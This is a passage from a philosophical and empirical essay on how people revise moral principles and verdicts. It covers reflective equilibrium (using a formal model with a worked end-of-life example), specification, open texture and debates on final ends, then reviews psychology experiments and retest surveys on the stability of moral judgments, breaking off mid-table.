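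K implies L but rules out V and T, so Ruth's commitments are inconsistent. This example uses the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' own examples, which are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. If Ruth takes K as her theory, it contradicts two of her four commitments, so account is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. Systematicity is 1 because the theory has a single principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she hasn't given up any commitments yet. The total is 0.913. If she instead treats L, V and T as three separate principles, they contradict only K, so account rises to 0.938, but systematicity falls to 0.75 and the total is 0.841. Leaving out one of the three raises the total slightly, to 0.851, and no other theory beats K, so Ruth adopts K. She then revises her commitments to fit it. Reversing both V and T brings the total to 0.975, slightly more than reversing only one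 (0.972). No further change improves the total, so she ends up believing that doctors must keep a ventilator running even when a conscious patient asks them to stop.

Now suppose that Ruth cares more about accounting for her convictions and less about having a tidy theory, so the weights become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. K scores 0.825 and the three-item list scores 0.906, so she gives up K and adopts the list.

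| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Ruth's final theory | What she gives up | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | K | V and T | 0.975 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | L, V and T | K | 0.944 |

Ruth began with the same moral commitments and the same facts both times. Only the weight she gave to simplicity differed, and this decided whether she revised the principle or the verdicts. Someone who saw two people reach opposite views from the same starting point could easily conclude that they had cared about different things from the start. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights or whether each person may choose her own. But they conclude that nobody can say whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative without first saying how much faithfulness counts.

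Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and in 95 percent of cases the process stopped at a position with the highest possible total. In the rest it stopped at a lower total, because a person who revises her theory and her commitments in turn can miss an improvement that requires changing both at once. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tried 576,000 combinations of settings across four variants of the model. They found that its behavior depended so much on the weights and the size of the pool that they could not say in general how well it performs. They also note in their *Introduction* that nobody has given a reason for squaring the ratios in the formulas. Ruth's example doesn't depend on the squaring, since she reaches the same two positions without it.

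### Specifying a norm

Neither of Ruth's final positions is very attractive. Most people would look for a better principle, perhaps S: "Doctors may stop a treatment that the patient refuses or would have refused, but may not kill her by other means." S implies L, V and T and contradicts K. If we add S to the pool, Ruth adopts it and gives up K under both sets of weights, with a final total of 0.996 each time. The two versions of Ruth disagreed because the pool lacked S. The model cannot supply S, because someone has to write the pool before the process starts, and in a hard case thinking of S may take most of the effort.

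Henry Richardson's *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990) describes how someone can resolve a hard case by making a norm more specific, which he calls specification. She adds clauses about what, when, why, by whom or by what means, and these must be relevant to the point of the original norm. She then judges the new norm by how well it fits with everything else she accepts, so Richardson's test of a good specification is wide reflective equilibrium. He contrasts specification with two more familiar ways of using principles. Deducing the verdict from a principle fails when principles conflict or don't clearly apply to the case. Weighing principles against each other yields a verdict, but often doesn't explain why one outweighed the other.

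S fails Richardson's conditions as a specification of K, because a doctor who switches off a ventilator at the patient's request complies with S but breaks K. If Ruth had started with the vaguer "do not kill", S might well meet the conditions. Whether she has specified her principle or replaced it therefore depends on how we word the original, and people seldom have an exact wording for their principles. An investigator would need to know what Ruth thought the old principle covered before she met the case.

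It is also easy to cheat, because a clause exempting the awkward case can save almost any principle. S itself may look like two principles joined by "but", which the model counts as one. DeGrazia and Millum offer a useful test: whether the revised principle has consequences for further cases. A clause that exempted only feeding tubes in Florida would be ad hoc. S has consequences for dialysis, antibiotics and blood transfusions, so Ruth can check it against her verdicts there. The conditions rule out evasions, but more than one specification can meet them, so they don't settle the disagreement between Ruth and George. George's view that a doctor kills when she withholds food in order to bring about death is also a relevant way to make "do not kill" more exact, and it has consequences for many other cases.

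### Rules that do not foresee every case

Friedrich Waismann's *Verifiability* (1945) argues that, for most concepts, no one can write a principle precise enough to cover every case in advance. Suppose an animal looked and behaved like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life in circumstances where cats do not. People would have no ready answer about whether it was a cat, and no rule of language would supply one. Waismann called this openness to unforeseen cases open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over actual heaps, and they could remove the vagueness by stipulating a number of grains. "Gold" is fairly precise but still has open texture, because a substance might some day pass every known test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation. People can close a gap in a definition only once they have thought of it,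 and the old definition of death had a gap that went unaddressed until ventilators exposed it.

H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart argues that legislators leave such questions unanswered because they don't know what combinations of facts the future will bring and because, as a result, their aim is not fully determinate. They wanted peace and quiet in the park, but they never considered whether to sacrifice some of it for children who would enjoy a toy car. When the case comes up, a judge has to choose between those interests, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

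If Hart is right, the people who taught "do not kill" before ventilators existed would have needed more than better foresight about the facts, because they had never had to choose between protecting awareness and protecting breathing.

In a 1958 exchange with Hart, Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words ever settle a case by themselves. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whether a rule against vehicles in the park forbids it depends on what the rule is for. Fuller's example suggests that a principle's purpose matters in easy cases too, and that they seem easy because nobody disputes the purpose. It also gives some support to the view that a hard case can be settled by examining the purpose more closely. Hart would answer that the purpose may itself have a gap.

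### Reasoning about final ends

The reasoning described so far starts from values that the person already has. David Hume denied that anyone can reason their way to a new terminal value or out of an old one. In an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. On Hume's view, reasoning can show him that exercise won't cure him, or that he has confused one disease with another, but it cannot show that his terminal value, avoiding pain, is mistaken.

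Hume's view allows terminal values to change, because feelings change and could alter a person's terminal values at any time. He denies that an argument could justify such a change. A Humean can accept the whole account of Joan, the questionnaire respondent who changed her answer, and still say that if she stopped valuing the life of an unaware body for its own sake, the change happened to her rather than being a conclusion she reached.

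Several philosophers have replied by looking at how people deliberate. Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that a person who chooses a means is usually choosing between ends as well, because each means serves some of the things she cares about and damages others. For example, a family at a patient's bedside has to decide whether they still want to prolong the patient's life, as well as how to do so most efficiently. A Humean can accept this description and answer that the family is finding out which of its desires is strongest.

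David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), pointed out that people often want something under a very vague description, such as a good life or an interesting holiday. They need to work out what would count as having it more than how to bring it about. This fits end-of-life decisions well, since nearly everyone wants "a good death" for a parent and many have never had to say what that is. But working out what an end amounts to does not show that one should have that end, and a Humean may add that feeling decides which version the person settles on.

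Richardson goes further in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), arguing that a person can seek something both for its own sake and for the sake of something else, such as a friendship valued for itself and as part of a good life. That person can therefore ask how any final end fits with and supports the others, and a poor fit is a reason to revise it. This answers Hume if coherence among ends is a standard of reason, but a Humean will say that coherence is one more thing that some people happen to want.

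In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram claims that people learn what matters from experience, much as they learn what is true, by trying things and generalizing from how they turn out. A man may think his mother's continued life will be precious to him whatever her condition, then find after two years at her bedside that it isn't precious in the way he expected. Millgram argues that agents who could never learn this way would do badly in new surroundings, because they would keep pursuing ends that suited the old ones. Humeans reply that the two years caused a new attitude without justifying it. That reply may seem too quick, because the man would probably say he had been wrong, and people don't say that about a mere change of taste.

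Kolnai and Wiggins show that we deliberate about our ends and that deliberation shapes them, which Hume's followers can accept. Richardson and Millgram need the stronger claim that coherence or experience can count for or against a final end. Humeans have declined to call this reason rather than refuting the claim. Final ends can change on either view, so the dispute bears more on whether we should respect a change than on whether to expect one.

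### Changed the value, or found out what it required?

Suppose Ruth used to say only "do not kill". After a long argument about one patient, she says that withdrawing a feeding tube the patient would have refused is not killing. Did her value change, or did she find out what it had always required?

A moral realist thinks there is a fact about this that doesn't depend on what Ruth or anyone else decides. People used the word "gold" for centuries before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and when chemists learned to tell gold from every lookalike, they found out what people had been talking about. The realist can say that Ruth may likewise have found out what killing is, or at least what is wrong with it. In law, Ronald Dworkin held a related view against Hart. He thought that a judge in a hard case should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the earlier decisions, and that such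 an answer nearly always exists. One weakness of the comparison with gold is that nobody has found anything like an atomic number for killing, so the realist has to rely on argument from cases, which is the procedure that left Ruth and George on opposite sides.

On the realist view, a change in Ruth's verdict is a change in her opinion about what is right, which may have become more or less accurate. It would be misleading to call values unstable on that basis. Repeated surveys would measure how reliable people's opinions are, but not whether what is right had changed.

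Constructivists think the right answer is whatever a suitable process of reflection would produce, and on some versions that process starts from the person's own values. On those versions, Ruth found out what her value required if good reflection from her starting point would have led only to this answer. But reflection can lead to more than one answer. Beisbart and colleagues describe a person whose starting commitments are so evenly balanced between two theories that a random choice in the first step determines where she ends up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that the course of reflection may affect which principles a person settles on. If different courses of reflection would have led Ruth to different answers, a constructivist of this kind should say that her earlier values did not determine the answer. Stability is then a matter of degree, and one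 could test it to some extent by giving similar people the same arguments in a different order.

The remaining answer is that there was no fact about how Ruth's principle applied to the feeding tube until she decided. This extends Hart's point about the toy car to morality. Her decision filled a gap in the principle, rather than changing it or discovering something already in it. If she later reverses herself, that will be a change. Two people who shared the old principle can fill the gap in opposite ways without either having misread it, and someone who predicts Ruth's answer from her old values is partly making the decision for her. The view has trouble explaining why Ruth felt that she could get the answer wrong. Its defender can reply that she could, because her judgments about clear cases limited her choice. An answer that also permitted doctors to poison healthy patients, for example,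 would have contradicted what she already believed. The defender can add that a decision under such tight limits can feel much like a discovery.

Brun's *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* discusses a popular response to the worry that Ruth and George are only arguing about the word "killing". It uses Rawls's distinction between a concept and people's conceptions of it. Two people can share the concept of democracy but propose different conceptions of it, so they disagree instead of talking past each other. Ruth and George may likewise share a concept of killing. That would explain how they can argue at all, but it leaves open whether the shared concept favored one of them from the start.

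Recent work on technology and morality divides along similar lines. Philip Nickel, in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (2020), discusses how mechanical ventilation and organ transplantation undermined old norms before people had agreed on new ones. He analyzes the result as uncertainty, in which people no longer knew what they owed one another. This analysis fits realism best, since a person who is uncertain usually assumes there is an answer she lacks. Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina, in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), follow the pragmatist John Dewey and treat values as tools people developed for earlier problems. When a technology creates a situation that the tools don't fit, people may reinterpret a value for that case, change it permanently or create a new one. On this account, a lasting change in a value can be a success even if the old value didn't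 already contain an answer.

Some changes that follow a new technology fall outside this dispute. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), an introduction to a collection of papers, describes an example from Manuel Cordes. British law used to bar a second trial of anyone a court had acquitted. DNA testing could now show convincingly that some of these people were guilty, and the old principle came to clash with what people felt about such cases. For Cordes, the case shows that a new belief about the facts can force a change in a moral principle, and the realist, the constructivist and Hart could all agree. People may have valued both finality and the conviction of the guilty just as much as before.

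All three answers fit the same sequence of verdicts, so a record of what Ruth said and when cannot show which is right. Evidence that a different route would have led her to a different conclusion would at least count against the claim that her earlier values had a single implication.

### Bad starting points and different end points

Critics of reflective equilibrium have concentrated on its starting point, which is what people already believe. Richard Brandt complained that it "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". He argued that a coherent set of beliefs may be a fiction unless some of them were credible to begin with, and that a person's confidence in a judgment doesn't make it credible. Peter Singer gave a reason to distrust some judgments in particular. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would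 kill five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one. Singer suggests that the first reaction is stronger because our ancestors evolved among face-to-face violence, whereas nobody could kill by throwing a switch until recently. He sees no moral importance in that difference. Something similar might explain why people find decisions about feeding tubes harder than decisions about ventilators, since withholding food from a helpless person is a much older way to kill than turning off a machine.

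In defense of reflective equilibrium, T. M. Scanlon argues that justification comes from the process of examining one's judgments and possibly altering them, not from having started with them. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, propose that theories about the reliability of intuition should enter the process as background theories. Someone who finds Singer's evolutionary explanation convincing should then trust her reaction to the footbridge case less. On this view, suspect judgments don't need to be filtered out beforehand. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* likewise defends the method without Rawls's filter. Singer replies that a method able to absorb any criticism is close to empty. The method does rule out treating any judgment as beyond revision, but that doesn't help much with a prejudice so firm that the person would give up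 everything else first.

Correction by background theory also depends on people being able to act on what they learn about their own biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), who found that the order and framing of moral cases influenced professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Someone who knows that order matters in general may still not know which of her own verdicts it has altered.

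Schwitzgebel has also invented a species to show that reflection can go wrong from a reasonable start. The Hedons at first agree with most humans that a life of knowledge, friendship and achievement is better than one of constant artificial pleasure. After reflection, they adopt a theory on which only pleasure matters, because they find it elegant. They conclude that they should eliminate themselves and fill their planet with contented cows. In the terms of the formal model, the Hedons give systematicity a lot of weight, as Ruth did when she kept K and gave up her view about the ventilator. Schwitzgebel worries that the method works only for beings whose strongest convictions are mostly their best ones, and that we may not be such beings.

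As Schwitzgebel acknowledges, the example assumes that the Hedons are mistaken, so it troubles realists most. A constructivist who accepts the Hedons' procedure has no independent standard for calling the result wrong, though many people would count that against constructivism. A defender could also say that the Hedons stopped too early, and that their conclusion should have led them to re-examine the theory. That may be true, but it means trusting the Hedons' original convictions more than the Hedons did.

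Even without such errors, people may end up with different positions. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model of Beisbart and colleagues to study how often this happens. According to a summary by Brun and colleagues, a simulated person who started from one set of commitments reached a single end point fairly often but not always. People with different starting commitments seldom reached the same one, though the process brought them closer together and left fewer pairs with incompatible positions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. In a later model by the same pair, people could see how others had classified a case, and the more they communicated, the more likely they were to converge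 on one principle. However, a group can also converge because its members copy one another's mistakes.

Scanlon does not think that divergence undermines the method. If two people reach different equilibria, each can review the other's steps to see where their choices differed and whose were better. If neither can find a fault, both positions may be justified. This is pluralism, but it doesn't mean that every position is justified. Freivogel's simulations give some support to that distinction, because far fewer positions survived as equilibria than were possible as starting points.

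Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, is less confident that the method belongs in ethics. It works for grammar, he argues, because a language is a tool for communicating and would fail if its speakers were mostly wrong about how to use it. Their judgments therefore have authority, even though any one speaker can make a mistake. He thinks something similar may hold for political institutions, which have to seem reasonable to the citizens who live under them. But a whole society could agree about whom it is acceptable to let die and be wrong, and its practices would still function. Millgram suggests instead that when a person finds that all her principles and verdicts fit together, she should take it as a signal to start trying out the views of people who disagree with her.

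## Experiments that confront people with a conflicting case

Under reflective equilibrium, a person whose principle conflicts with their verdict on a case can give up either one. Psychologists have run experiments to find out which one people give up in practice, and a few of these experiments also tested whether the change lasts.

### A principle meets a counterexample

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) is the most direct test. It used a utilitarian principle, one based on judging acts by how much good they do overall. Under this principle, when lives are at stake, people must use "whatever means necessary" to keep as many people alive as possible. Most people agree strongly with this when they read it on its own. In the counterexample, Transplant, people judge whether it is acceptable to take one person's organs, killing him, to save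 five dying patients, and almost everyone says it is not.

In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online each judged six short stories. One group read Transplant last, while a control group never saw it. Everyone then rated their agreement with six statements on a slider, starting with the principle. About six hours later, 67 of them rated the principle again without rereading Transplant.

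Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the experiment compares two groups rather than tracking individual changes of mind. Among those who came back, the Transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread) straight after the stories and 0.59 six hours later. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the 0.79 gap means that a random member of the control group would rate the principle higher than a random member of the Transplant group about 71% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With only about 70 people, the true gap could plausibly be as small as 0.3 or as large as 1.3.

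A second experiment, with 117 people left at the end, had the same result. If one person were picked at random from each group, the control participant's rating would be higher about 82 times in 100 at first and 80 times after the delay. Horne and colleagues also added two groups who rated the principle only after the delay. Between those two groups, the figure was 67 times in 100.

Those two groups matter because participants may guess what an experiment is for. Someone who has just condemned the organ harvest, and then reads about "whatever means necessary", can easily see the connection and lower the slider to look consistent. Horne and colleagues hid their aim among unrelated stories and statements, and they left numbers off the slider so that people could not easily repeat an earlier answer. The people who first saw the principle hours later, after four other stories, had the least reason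 to try to look consistent. The effect was smaller for them, as one would expect if part of the immediate effect came from trying to look consistent, but the groups were too small to establish that difference. About two thirds of the participants never came back. Their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did, which makes a biased sample less likely.

A new fact cannot explain the result, because participants learned nothing about medicine from Transplant. Random slips would have affected both groups equally, and a passing mood would probably have faded by the evening. The wording is harder to rule out, since Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have had killing in mind when they read "whatever means necessary". A woman who pictured an ambulance running red lights would agree with the principle. After reading Transplant, she notices that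 it also permits killing and changes her rating, although her values have not changed. Other participants may have made the principle more exact or given it less weight. A single rating cannot distinguish between these changes, and nothing in the results suggests that anyone stopped caring how many people live.

Transplant is also not a borderline case, because the principle clearly covers it and people clearly reject what the principle implies. The experiment shows people revising a general claim to fit a firm verdict, as DeGrazia and Millum's doctor might. In the Terri Schiavo case, by contrast, many people had no firm verdict to start from.

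### The order in which the cases come

Psychologists have also created conflicts with Singer's two trolley cases, Switch (diverting the trolley) and Push (shoving the man off the footbridge). The usual justification for treating them differently is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. George relied on a version of this distinction when he objected to withdrawing Schiavo's food in order to bring about her death.

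In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. People who saw Push first condemned it and then tended to condemn Switch too, while those who saw Switch first accepted it but still condemned Push. Order affected the philosophers' judgments as much as those of the comparison groups. This undercut the "expertise defense", the term used in the Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* for the argument that we can learn little about experts from findings about untrained people.

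At the end, the participants said whether killing one person as a means to saving several was better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect if they had seen Switch first, but only 46 percent if they had seen Push first. A second pair of cases concerned moral luck, which raises questions such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat the cases differently, 70 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both pairs were in the reverse order. Every philosopher had read every case by then, so some of them had apparently picked a principle to fit verdicts that the order had helped to produce.

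That is close to the constructivist's test of whether people's earlier values determine the answer. However, the result did not replicate in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's (2015) *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59 percent endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 percent when it came second. The new study differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were both unfamiliar with the earlier research and in the conditions closest to the original, too few for a fair comparison. Even so, the claim that order changes philosophers' principles now rests mainly on the 2012 study.

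The effect on verdicts is much better established. On a scale where 7 means "extremely morally bad", the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The average for Push hardly changed, going from 5.5 to 5.2. The verdict people were less sure of seems to have shifted towards the one they were surer of, which gives some support to Rawls's idea of starting from confident judgments.

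Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The order also affected philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. A minute or two is very little time to reflect on a moral question, so longer thought might still reduce the effect.

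The same participants chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would "die", but only 32 percent did when they were described by how many would "be saved". When participants considered a second disaster after seeing the other wording, their answers moved closer to an even split. This counts against one possible defense of their answers, that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. If that were the reason, the wording should have had the same effect on the second disaster.

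The framing result is noise because the facts were the same throughout, like the difference between Joan's "stop feeding her" and "allow her to die". Order effects are also noise if they disappear afterwards. They would be more than noise if hearing one case first led someone to keep a principle for years, but neither study followed up with its participants later.

### Two cases side by side

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay, Cushman and Bazerman (2017) had people consider two trolley cases at the same time. One was Switch, which they call Divert. In the other, Drop, a lever drops a person off the footbridge into the trolley's path. Using a lever in both cases removes the physical contact that makes pushing feel worse. Three principles give different combinations of answers to the two cases.

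| Principle | Divert | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: bring about the best outcome | Act | Act |
| Action principle: do no harm | Don't act | Don't act |
| Intention principle: do no intended harm | Act | Don't act |

Most people who see the cases separately answer in line with the intention principle. When Barak-Corren and Bazerman's participants considered the cases together, they tended to reject that principle in favor of either the utilitarian answer or the action principle. In further studies, participants who had to choose between two harmful acts preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more repugnant.

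Each person's answers became more consistent, but people did not necessarily come to agree. Suppose ten people all accept Divert and reject Drop. After they see both cases together, five accept both and five reject both. Each now has a simpler position, but the group has gone from complete agreement to an even split on both cases. Similarly, Ruth, the chaplain in the formal model, reached two different positions depending on how much weight she gave to a tidy theory.

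The joint answers are not necessarily closer to what people really value. Earlier research found that people also change their preferences in this way outside ethics. When people consider job offers one at a time, they tend to prefer one that pays them and similar candidates $75,000 each to one that pays them $85,000 and the others $95,000. When they see both offers at once, they prefer the larger salary. Someone could call the second choice more rational, or could say that the comparison drew attention to the money and away from the unfairness.

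A similar doubt applies to the trolley result. Barak-Corren and Bazerman expected joint presentation to favor principles that people can easily state. The intention principle is hard to state, and in an earlier study most people could not explain why they judged the two kinds of case differently. Participants may have dropped a distinction they cared about because they could not put it into words. A supporter of George's view could reasonably ask for an experiment in which researchers explain the distinction before participants judge the cases.

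More recently, Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, tested 719 people across six studies using dilemmas about sacrificing a person to save others. They found that which act people judge more moral can depend on how researchers ask, even when the questions should be equivalent. Presenting cases together is therefore one of several ways of asking, and it doesn't necessarily reveal what a person values on reflection.

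These results cannot come from new facts about the cases, and random inattention would not make answers more consistent. They do not show whether people made a principle more exact, changed how they weighed two concerns against each other, or used whichever principle came to mind first.

### Reasons seldom reverse a verdict

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, tested whether reading reasons changes people's moral choices. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. Most kept their first answer whichever reasons they had read. People who read only opposing reasons switched somewhat more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small. Participants also tended to rate the reasons on their own side as better.

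The people who read only supporting reasons are the baseline. Those who switch anyway were probably wavering already, so only the extra switching in the other groups counts as an effect of opposing reasons. This design also lets researchers see an individual reverse a decision, which the comparison between groups in Horne and colleagues' experiments does not.

Horne and colleagues measured agreement with a principle, while Stanley and colleagues measured a verdict, so their results need not conflict. In both experiments, people mostly kept their verdicts. Horne and colleagues suggest that people can dismiss outside evidence but find it harder to dismiss one of their own judgments. That fits both results, although neither experiment compared the two sources of conflict directly. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that people give up an abstract principle more easily than an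 answer they have just given about a person in a story.

Reflection can still change which considerations matter to people. According to PsyPost, Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. This fits poorly with the theory that deliberation favors utilitarian answers, while emotion produces the judgment that some acts are simply forbidden. Barak-Corren and Bazerman's participants had also moved in both directions. But Ng and colleagues did not control which reasons people thought about, so it is unclear whether the change came from reflection in general or from those particular reasons.

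### Trolleys and real convictions

Many of these stories are unlike anything the participants have faced. Barak-Corren and Bazerman concede that trolley cases are hypothetical, involve strange choices and require people to suspend disbelief, but argue that they reliably produce a vivid conflict between respecting someone's rights and increasing overall welfare, and that psychologists understand them better than the alternatives. This is a good reason to use trolley cases to study how people handle a conflict, but a much weaker reason to think that convictions about abortion or euthanasia would change as quickly. A participant can lower her agreement with "whatever means necessary" without consequences, but someone who has argued about euthanasia for 20 years may have friendships, a place in a church and a reputation that depend on her view.

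Horne and colleagues expect that people with strong convictions, especially public ones, may instead deny that the troublesome case falls under their belief. This denial could be specification if the belief had left the case open, but if the belief plainly covered the case, the denial only protects it from a counterexample.

Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, came closer to testing real convictions. They surveyed 137 students taking a moral philosophy course at Princeton University and 62 who were not, at the start and end of a semester. They analysed answers on twelve controversies, including euthanasia, abortion, the death penalty and eating meat. On a 7-point scale, the philosophy students' answers moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' did, counting movement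 in either direction. The philosophy students were also more likely to reverse their position.

The study needs a control group because some answers change even when nobody intervenes. A student who wavers between 3 and 5 can show a change of 2 points without having learned anything. Comparing the philosophy students with the control group corrects for such changes, as long as both groups waver equally. The students chose their own courses, so the groups could have differed from the start, but Oktar and colleagues found no systematic differences in their initial views or in measures such as open-mindedness.

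Oktar and colleagues also asked students how much they relied on intuition and on deliberation for each judgment. The philosophy students reported relying more on deliberation by the end, but this increase did not predict a change of view. Relying less on intuition did predict one, most clearly among students who had relied on it heavily at first. Perhaps the course gave these students reasons to distrust their first reactions. The link was very weak, though, with each one-point fall in reported reliance on intuition predicting, on average, only about 0.04 of a point more change in view. The measure also depends on students knowing why they hold their views, and a philosophy course teaches them what a good explanation sounds like.

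The study makes ordinary noise an unlikely explanation for the extra change, but all the other explanations remain possible over a semester. Students who read about farming, climate change or the effects of charity may have learned facts that changed their verdicts but not their values. Because the scale ran from "morally wrong in most or all cases" to "morally right in most or all cases", a student could also change her answer by making an exception for some kinds of euthanasia, without changing what she values about life. The second survey came at the end of the course, so it cannot show whether the new views lasted beyond it.

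### Boundaries that move without an argument

In some experiments, people seem to revise a concept even though no one gives them a conflicting case or an argument. David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, asked people to act as members of a research ethics committee and judge a long series of proposed studies. Participants who saw fewer clearly unethical proposals as the series went on began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had approved earlier. People's judgments shifted in a similar way when they decided whether dots were blue or purple and whether faces looked threatening. With the dots, the effect persisted even when the experimenters warned people about it or paid them to be consistent.

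The participants seem to have judged each proposal partly against the ones they had just seen. A more charitable reading is that some used "unethical" to mean "among the worst of these" and kept applying that rule as the set changed. On either reading, their answers changed because the mix of cases changed, and no new fact about any one proposal or new terminal value is needed to explain it. The committee's decisions alone could be mistaken for a refinement of its idea of what is unethical, but the participants had met no new kind of case that called for a more exact rule. It would be useful to know whether people would return to their old boundary if they saw the old mix again, because a boundary that moves back so easily is probably not a lasting revision.

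In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a magic trick to reverse people's answers to a moral survey. People filled in a paper questionnaire about moral principles and current controversies, and a hidden mechanism replaced two of the statements with their opposites while leaving the ratings unchanged. A person who had agreed that an act was permissible now appeared to have agreed that it was not. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, most missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

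Few people could have learned a relevant fact or abandoned a terminal value during those minutes. Some may have noticed the switch and kept quiet, or assumed they had misread the question the first time. Even so, a fluent justification is weak evidence that the reasons in it produced the answer. If Joan explains her September answer well, she could be accurately describing how she changed her mind, or she could have come up with the explanation when the researcher asked.

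A false record of people's answers can also change their later views. Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and others (2018) used the same kind of trick on political opinions and asked again a week later. Participants' views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was larger among those who had argued for those answers.

### The mind of a patient in a vegetative state

One set of experiments concerns the persistent vegetative state, the condition at the center of the Schiavo case. In *More Dead than Dead*, Kurt Gray, Anne Knickman and Daniel Wegner (2011) asked people to read about a man who, depending on the version, survived a car accident, died or entered a persistent vegetative state. They then judged his mental capacities, such as whether he could remember his life or have feelings. People rated these capacities lower when he was in a vegetative state than when he was dead.

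Taken literally, this makes no medical sense, since a dead man's brain does nothing. A second experiment traced the result to belief in an afterlife and to a tendency to think of the patient as a body. People can imagine the dead man somewhere else, still himself, while the patient is lying in a hospital bed. In a third experiment, people judged an early death better than a vegetative state. The difference in perceived mind was especially large among religious participants. This doesn't conflict with George's argument, which never depended on how much of a mind Schiavo had, though it may seem odd given how many religious groups wanted her feeding to continue.

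Each participant read one version of the story, so these experiments do not show anyone changing a verdict. They do complicate the first explanation of Joan's change, that she formed a new belief about the facts. "There is nobody there" sounds like a factual belief, and a neurologist's evidence can support it. But if people's impressions of a patient's mind also depend on whether they are thinking about her body, they may answer differently when a questionnaire describes her breathing and feeding tube rather than her marriage. Joan would then report a new belief about the patient because of the wording. To detect this, a researcher would have to vary the description while keeping the diagnosis fixed, and ask Joan both how aware she thinks the patient is and what the doctors should do.

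## Surveys that put the same moral questions again

Most experiments on conflicting cases end within a day, so they cannot show how often people would have changed their answers anyway. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again when nothing relevant has happened in between.

### Retests over days and weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, reports two studies that recruited 30 and 82 people online. In each session, participants looked at 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. The patients in the second study differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly relatives depended on them, how long they had waited, how many hours they could work afterwards and how much they weighed. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their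 details rearranged on the screen so that participants would be less likely to recognize them. Participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Many dropped out, and the results are based on the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three hard. In one easy pair, one patient would gain ten more years of life than the other and was the only one who would be able to work. Participants chose that patient 99.7 percent of the time. In one hard pair, one patient had waited longer and had an elderly relative to support, while the other would gain ten more years of life. Choices split 53 to 47. The table gives the average response stability, which is the share of times a person gave their own most frequent answer.

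| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
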